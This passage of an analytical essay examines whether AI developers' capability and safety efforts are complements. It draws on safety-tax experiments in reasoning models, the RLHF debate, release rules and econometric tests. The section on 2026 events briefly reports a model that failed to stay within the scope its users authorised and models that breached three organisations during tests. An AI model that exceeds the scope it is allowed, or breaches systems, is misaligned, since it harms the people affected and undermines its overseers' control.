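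| Reasoning model | GPQA, no safety training | GPQA, DirectRefusal | GPQA, SafeChain | Harmful, no safety training | Harmful, DirectRefusal | Harmful, SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek distilled | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The base model scored 40.4% on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions. Reasoning training raised both figures for all three models. DirectRefusal then removed nearly all the harmful answers, along with most or all of the gain in GPQA accuracy. SafeChain lowered accuracy less but left many more harmful answers, and for LIMO it lowered accuracy by 8 points without reducing harmful answers.

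Capability effort here is reasoning training, and safety effort is the fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues report three of the four cells, omitting the base model with safety training. Even without that cell, the cross-difference in scores is clearly negative for DirectRefusal. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it lowered s1.1's score from 40.0% to 13.3%, a loss of 26.7 points. The base model scored only 16.7%, so it could not have lost as much. On GPQA, the base model would have had to fall below 17.2% to lose more points than s1.1, while random guessing among four options gives 25%. SafeChain's losses are small enough that its cross-difference could have either sign, depending on the missing cell.

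Part of this result arises because a stronger model has more capability to lose. If DirectRefusal removed the same proportion of capability from both models, capability and safety investment would be substitutes for a developer that values each point of capability equally, and independent for one whose value rises with the logarithm of capability.

The harm figures imply the opposite. DirectRefusal removed 59.6 points of harmful answers from s1.1, but could have removed at most 16.7 points from the base model. Safety training therefore prevented more harm in the stronger model, which makes the accident term positive. Whether the efforts are complements in the developer's payoff depends on how much the developer loses from harmful answers compared with weaker reasoning, which the experiment does not measure.

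Other teams report no such loss in reasoning. According to Huang and colleagues, the SafeChain team found that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, and DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a later training stage that improved harmlessness while also refining reasoning. Huang's team suggests a partial explanation, which is that data resembling a model's own writing may disturb its reasoning less. A DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain data, and the DeepSeek-based model lost only 1 point on GPQA, which would be two questions on a test of 198. The same model also gained little safety from SafeChain, with harmful answers falling by less than 9 points.

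Later methods follow up this idea. *ThinkSafe* (2026) steers a reasoning model towards refusing harmful requests, has it write out its safety reasoning, and then trains it on the result. Its tests on Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models found favourable trade-offs between safety and reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other approaches. One freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training, and another filters safety examples from an existing reasoning model. The review also cites evidence that shorter reasoning traces give a better trade-off. This seems to conflict with the s1.1 results, where DirectRefusal, which uses short traces, lowered average reasoning accuracy by about half a point for each point of harm removed, while SafeChain, which uses long traces, lowered it by about a quarter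 of a point. DirectRefusal may have had the worse trade-off because it repeats one fixed trace, rather than because its traces are short.

*SAVeR²* (2026) starts with training on safety reasoning, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finishes with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the model's level before safety training, and as zero if performance rises, so the measure cannot show gains in reasoning from safety training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" cause, but Anthropic's large models are a counterexample. The claims of success also deserve some caution, since each team is reporting on its own method.

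If one of these methods did remove the tax at every level of reasoning ability, safety training would no longer affect capability, and only the accident term, which is usually positive, would remain. If a developer's capability and safety efforts had been substitutes because safety training erased its reasoning gains, they could then become complements, and a safety subsidy would raise its capability effort instead of lowering it.

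*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, tested 32 released models with between 3 and 235 billion parameters against attacks meant to produce unsafe answers. The three safest, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, were all reasoning models, and the researchers attribute this to reasoning and self-reflection. The result seems at first to conflict with *ThinkSafe*, which cites a negative correlation between reasoning ability and safety.

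The findings may be compatible. Huang's three models were finished models that then received reasoning training but no further safety training, and the Huawei researchers also found that further training and distillation can degrade safety. If developers do more safety work on their strongest models, capability and safety will rise together in a ranking of released models, even where reasoning training on its own makes a model less safe.

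### The dispute over RLHF research

Safety researchers disagree about whether work such as RLHF, which makes models both safer and more useful, has done more good than harm. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and co-authored OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, defends his work on the method between 2017 and 2020. He does not accept, though, that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

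One of his premises is that RLHF made little difference to the commercial value of AI. He thinks imitation learning, which trains a model to copy good answers, "works nearly as well", and that improvised fixes can deal with the most obvious problems. If this is right, the spillover γ is small, and research on RLHF cannot have sped up capability by much.

Experiments testing this premise have had mixed results. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred an RLHF model's answers to those of an imitation-trained model 73% of the time. That is more than a slight difference, although the RLHF model had also learned from the extra data in the rankings. Askell and colleagues found that models trained to rank answers did much better than models trained to imitate them when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, and that this advantage tended to grow with model size. Ranking gave little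 advantage when answers were simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests. The coding test on which a good prompt slightly beat RLHF also supports Christiano. So the spillover from RLHF looks large where quality is a matter of taste, as in much of a chatbot's work, and small where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

A commenter on the post credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, arguing that it was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter also argues that ChatGPT advanced capability by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and guesses that the effect was equivalent to an investment on the order of $10 billion.

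The InstructGPT comparisons support the first step of this argument, since they show a strong preference for RLHF at a fixed model size. No experiment on models can test the rest, which concerns how companies and investors reacted. The argument also combines two effects of RLHF, a direct gain in capability (the spillover) and an increase in companies' spending on capability. Part of that extra spending was by OpenAI's rivals, whose response could be large even if RLHF and capability work were substitutes within OpenAI.

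Another comment in the discussion expresses doubt that anyone could have prevented RLHF by not working on it. It argues that the team that built ChatGPT already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have arrived at RLHF or an equally good method. If companies had not adopted RLHF, it adds, the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked just as well. Benchmark scores cannot test these claims about what would have happened without the research. If true, they would also weaken the case for RLHF's benefits, since working on a method that others would have built anyway adds little safety.

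Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika instead ask, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, whether research improves the balance between safety and capability, and they provide a template for researchers to assess their own papers. Work that raises both together may leave that balance unchanged. *Safetywashing*, which Hendrycks co-wrote, lays out the arguments for and against treating alignment as a separate field. Critics of alignment research argue that people prefer smarter models, so training on human preferences trains general competence. Defenders of the field distinguish between what a system can do and how readily people can direct it.

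The correlations of 62% and 79% between preference benchmarks and capability support the critics, but only on what those benchmarks measure. The benchmarks do not test the defenders' main worry, that a very capable system might pursue a goal nobody intended. *Safetywashing* acknowledges that if such rare failures persist as models improve, today's alignment benchmarks do not capture them.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard is close to comparing b, the number of units of capability whose danger one unit of safety effort offsets, with the spillover γ. It omits the developer's own response, U_cs/|U_cc|, which is part of the condition for a subsidy to lower risk. The experiments bear mostly on γ, but they also suggest that b differs between the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were much easier to provoke into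 harmful behaviour than models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues, whose method had no separate harmlessness training, found that InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be respectful and much more toxic text when told to be toxic. For misuse, then, b may be close to zero or negative for helpfulness training, which is also the part of RLHF that customers are most willing to pay for. A subsidy for RLHF that did not separate the two kinds of comparison would fund both.

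## Release rules, customer demand and tests for complementarity

Experiments on models measure test scores, but a developer chooses its capability effort c and safety effort s based on what they earn. Safety work that leaves every capability score unchanged can still raise the return on capability effort. This happens if, without that work, the developer could not sell the model or customers would pay less for it.

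### Release rules

A release rule lets a developer sell a model only if it passes safety tests. A government can impose the rule, or a company can adopt its own. Markets may have the same effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* mentions a 2025 model by Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt in which a provider can enter the market only if its system is safe enough compared with others.

Suppose first that the rule requires the same safety effort for every model. Below that level, a larger training run adds no revenue because the developer cannot sell the model. At or above it, the larger run adds the difference in market value between the larger and smaller models. That difference is the cross-difference, and it is positive, so capability and safety efforts are complements.

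A rule may instead demand more safety effort for more capable models, for example by requiring s ≥ ac, where c is capability effort and s is safety effort. The payoff is then no longer supermodular everywhere, because an increase in safety effort that permits the release of a small model but not a large one raises only the small model's value. But a developer that earns nothing from an unreleased model never chooses to build one, so the analysis can be limited to pairs (c, s) that satisfy the rule. These pairs form a lattice and Topkis's theorem applies to them, so a safety subsidy never lowers capability effort.

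The table shows a hypothetical developer that values capability at 20√c and pays 1 per unit of each type of effort. The subsidy halves the price of safety effort.

| Safety effort required per unit of capability effort (a) | c, no subsidy | s, no subsidy | c, subsidy | s, subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 64 | 32 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 18.8 | 16 | 48 |

Tightening the rule always reduces capability effort. Safety effort rises at first, then falls because the developer builds a much smaller system that needs less of it. The subsidy raises both efforts by the same percentage, so their ratio stays at the level set by the rule. If risk is given by the earlier index K − bs, where b is the protection from each unit of safety effort, the subsidy lowers risk only when b is above 1/a.

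Real tests are uncertain. Let P be the chance of passing, and suppose it follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in s − ac, so that safety effort raises it and capability effort lowers it. If the developer earns V(c) only when it passes, then

U_cs = P(1 − P) × (V′ − a(1 − 2P)V)

This could be negative for a developer that is likely to fail, but it is always positive at the developer's best choice. A developer that makes some capability effort increases it until P × V′ − aP(1 − P)V equals the price of that effort. The price is positive, so V′ must be larger than a(1 − P)V, which is at least as large as a(1 − 2P)V.

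A developer can still use an unreleased model for its own research, which weakens the complementarity that a release rule creates. If 40% of the model's value comes from internal use, the rule creates only 60% as much complementarity. The effect also weakens if the rule relies on a test, such as TruthfulQA, that tracks general capability. If a larger training run is enough to pass without any safety work, the rule makes capability and safety effort substitutes, because safety effort matters only to a developer with a small model.

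### Customers who pay for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* works out how much of its customers' demand for safety reaches the company that trains the model. One provider sells access to several competing businesses. It first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each business over the access fee. Each business adds safety training of its own and finally decides how much to sell. For each unit it sells, a business pays

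w + g / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here w is the cost with a perfectly safe model, and g is the extra cost of accidents with no additional training. The amount of safety data the provider has is n, and the amount the business has is k. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data helps less with a particular business's tasks, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data increases.

Each business has a target for the total, k + n^ρ, and adds only what the provider has not supplied. The target rises when a more capable AI model lowers w, because the business then sells more. The economic model's main result for this question is that total safety investment rises or stays the same when w falls.

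The provider does not choose w in this model, so the paper does not show whether safer models would lead it to spend more on capability. The provider's profit formula gives a partial answer, because if capability raises the return on safety, safety also raises the return on capability. While businesses still do their own safety training, more safety work by the provider saves them the cost of that training. This saving does not depend on w, so safety and capability are independent for the provider. The two are complements only once businesses do no safety training of their own, because the provider's work then reduces accidents directly, and that is worth more when businesses sell more.

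The next table illustrates this with invented values. The "stake" is what a business stands to lose from accidents, and a more capable model raises it from 100 to 144. The provider receives half of the gains from each deal, β is 1, ρ is ½, and safety data costs everyone 1 per unit.

| Business customers | Stake of each | Provider's safety data (n) | Each business's own data (k) | Total (k + √n) |
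|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| 12 | 144 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 60 | 100 | 131 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 60 | 144 | 167 | 0 | 12.9 |

With 12 customers, the provider does not respond to the higher stake. With 60 customers, each unit of its work helps so many businesses that it does all the safety training itself, and it does more when the model is more capable. A developer with a few large customers that adapt its model may therefore gain little from combining capability and safety work, even though every customer wants safety.

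The provider also does too little safety work, because it receives only part of the benefit. With 12 customers, it does 9 units, but 36 would maximise the industry's total profit. In that case, a small subsidy to the provider would not raise total safety, because each business would cut its own training to match. The government would have to subsidise the businesses instead.

These results assume identical businesses, a single provider and a model that is not good enough to let one business drive out the rest. They also hold g fixed as capability grows, although some safety problems ease as models improve and others worsen.

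### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra models resembles a release rule. In September 2026 the company began rolling out GPT-6 Astra but limited its full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Later that month it shelved the public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had already paid to develop the model, and its public sales now depend on further safety work, as they would under a release rule. However, one withheld model does not show that OpenAI would train larger models if safety work were cheaper.

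Anthropic's conduct in August 2026 looks more like substitution, since safety effort rose while some capability effort fell. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It still released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

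Neither move identifies the sign of U_cs. A company cannot hire 150 experienced engineers in a week, so its staff is fixed in the short run, and more safety effort means less capability effort even if the two are strong complements. Anthropic had also just disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. A company that becomes more worried about accidents wants more safety effort and less capability effort, much as it would under higher liability, and this can happen whether U_cs is positive or negative.

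By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Such a pause looks like substitution over a few weeks, but it could look like complementarity over a year, because safety work would allow the next training run to start.

### Two tests on company data

Economists have faced the same difficulty with ordinary firms, whose managers also adopt practices for reasons outsiders cannot see. Berry, Khwaja and colleagues (2014), in *Structural models of complementary choices*, describe two main tests. The first asks whether firms that do more of one thing also do more of the other, after controlling for observable differences between firms. One such study examined research incentives and the importance of scientific publications for researchers' careers. The second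 asks whether adopting both practices raises output by more than the sum of the gains from adopting each alone. This is the cross-difference again, calculated from the average output of four groups of firms, one for each combination of practices. *Technological and Organizational Capital*, a study of Swiss firms, calls this the performance differences approach and credits it to a handbook chapter by Brynjolfsson and Milgrom (2012), *Complementarity in Organizations*.

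The first test can miss complementarity even with perfect data. Van Biesebroeck (2006), in *Complementarities in Automobile Production*, cites theoretical work showing that firms may upgrade complementary inputs at different times, because each upgrade has a fixed cost or takes time to learn. A developer might buy chips one year and build up its safety team the next. An economist comparing annual budgets would see spending on the two move in opposite directions.

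Hidden causes are a bigger problem for both tests. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that the direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns to them are correlated.

A simple payoff shows how this affects the first test. Let each developer maximise

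xc + ys − c²/2 − s²/2 + mcs

where x and y are its own returns to capability and safety effort, which outsiders cannot see, and m is the true interaction. If x and y vary equally between developers and have correlation r, the correlation between the efforts that developers choose is

((1 + m²)r + 2m) / (1 + m² + 2mr)

| True interaction (m) | r = −0.8 | r = 0 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (complements) | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
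| 0 (independent) | −0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.3 (substitutes) | −0.94 | −0.55 | 0.45 |

The right-hand column could describe developers that differ in wealth. Richer developers can spend more on both capability and safety, so the two rise together even if they are substitutes. The left-hand column could describe developers that differ in how much they fear a disaster, since those that fear it more spend more on safety and less on capability, even if the two are complements. Frontier developers differ in both ways, and nobody knows which difference matters more.

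### Why measuring output does not solve the problem

Developers choose the efforts that suit them, so the four groups differ in more than those choices. The second test may therefore be no more reliable than the first, even though it uses results.

Suppose there are nine equally common types of developer. Capability effort alone and safety effort alone are each worth 10, −3 or −10 to a developer, and every combination occurs. Making both efforts adds 5, so they are complements. Each developer picks whatever gives it the most. Those that make both efforts earn 16.3 on average, those that make only one earn 10, and those that make neither earn 0. The test gives 16.3 + 0 − 10 − 10 = −3.7, which is negative even though the efforts are complements. This happens because the group making both includes developers for which one effort alone would lose money, which lowers the group's average. Berry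 and colleagues report that when the hidden returns to each practice are independent, standard regressions understate complementarity and can reverse its sign.

Positively correlated returns cause the opposite mistake, making independent efforts look complementary. Suppose the two efforts don't interact. Strong developers gain 10 from each and do both. Weaker ones gain 2 from one effort and would lose 3 on the other, so they do only one. The weakest gain from neither and do neither. The test gives 20 + 0 − 2 − 2 = 16, entirely because the developers differ in strength.

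Berry and colleagues also warn that testing only two practices may make substitutes look like complements if a third practice interacts with both. In the earlier example with three activities, spending on RLHF and on containment could both rise with the size of training runs even though RLHF and containment are substitutes.

Evidence from ordinary firms is mixed, perhaps partly for these reasons. Ennen and Richter reviewed the empirical studies and found that complementarities come from combining dissimilar resources well, but that results for individual organisational and staffing practices are inconsistent. *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity* reports that representative evidence that computers and workplace reorganisation together explain the productivity growth of the early 2000s is hard to find. Its data may capture only short-run effects.

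### A shock to one input

Athey and Stern show that economists can consistently test for complementarity by using outside events that each change the return to one practice and have no other link to performance. With these events, economists can estimate the output equation and the firm's demand for each practice together.

Van Biesebroeck applied the idea to North American car plants between 1994 and 2004, measuring productivity by the hours needed to assemble a vehicle. He studied building more models in one plant, using flexible assembly lines and bringing outsourced work in-house. Plants far from the centre of the industry outsource less, and he argues that distance has no separate effect on productivity within a country. Flexible lines and in-house work each made plants less productive alone, but they reduced the cost of building many models. A developer could be in a similar position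 if safety work costs it money in general but lowers the cost of deploying a very capable system. Hong, Kueng and Yang's *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay* uses regional differences in how steeply Canadian income taxes rise, which affect the adoption of performance pay.

The ideal event for testing complementarity at an AI developer would make safety effort cheaper without changing the return on capability effort. Under the payoff used for the correlation table, an extra unit of return on safety effort raises capability effort by 0.33 if m is 0.3 and lowers it by 0.33 if m is −0.3. The hidden correlation r does not matter as long as the event is unrelated to x and y.

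Few recent events have changed the incentive for only safety or only capability work while leaving the interaction between them unchanged. A fall in chip prices makes both cheaper, and a serious accident changes how developers see the returns to both. A new release rule changes the interaction itself, so comparing developers before and after it would not reveal what the interaction had been. A tax credit for safety research in one region would come closer, provided that developers could not relabel capability work to claim it. Relabeling would raise recorded safety effort and lower recorded capability effort, making the two look like substitutes even though the actual work had not changed.

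An outside economist would need at least the following.

| Information | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Spending on capability and safety, separately and over time | Anthropic's draft prospectus gives no figure for safety |
| Shares of compute by purpose | one sample week from Anthropic, and a 2023 pledge from OpenAI |
| Earnings from each model | company totals, partly from press reports |
| Models withheld after safety tests | the cases that developers disclose or reporters discover |
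| A shock to one effort only | no clear case so far |

Even complete financial accounts would miss part of the developer's payoff, because earnings in a year without a disaster don't reflect the losses that safety work prevented. Those losses are the accident term, which usually pushes capability and safety efforts towards being complements, so a test based on earnings would tend to understate complementarity.

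There are also very few frontier developers, whereas Van Biesebroeck could use nearly every car assembly plant on the continent. A developer has more data about itself than any outsider does. It could give extra safety staff to a random half of its projects and see whether those projects then request more or less compute for capability work. It would have to record these requests before dividing up the available chips, because with a fixed supply one project's gain would be another's loss. This experiment would measure the interaction within projects, but not the effect of a company-wide decision to withhold a model.
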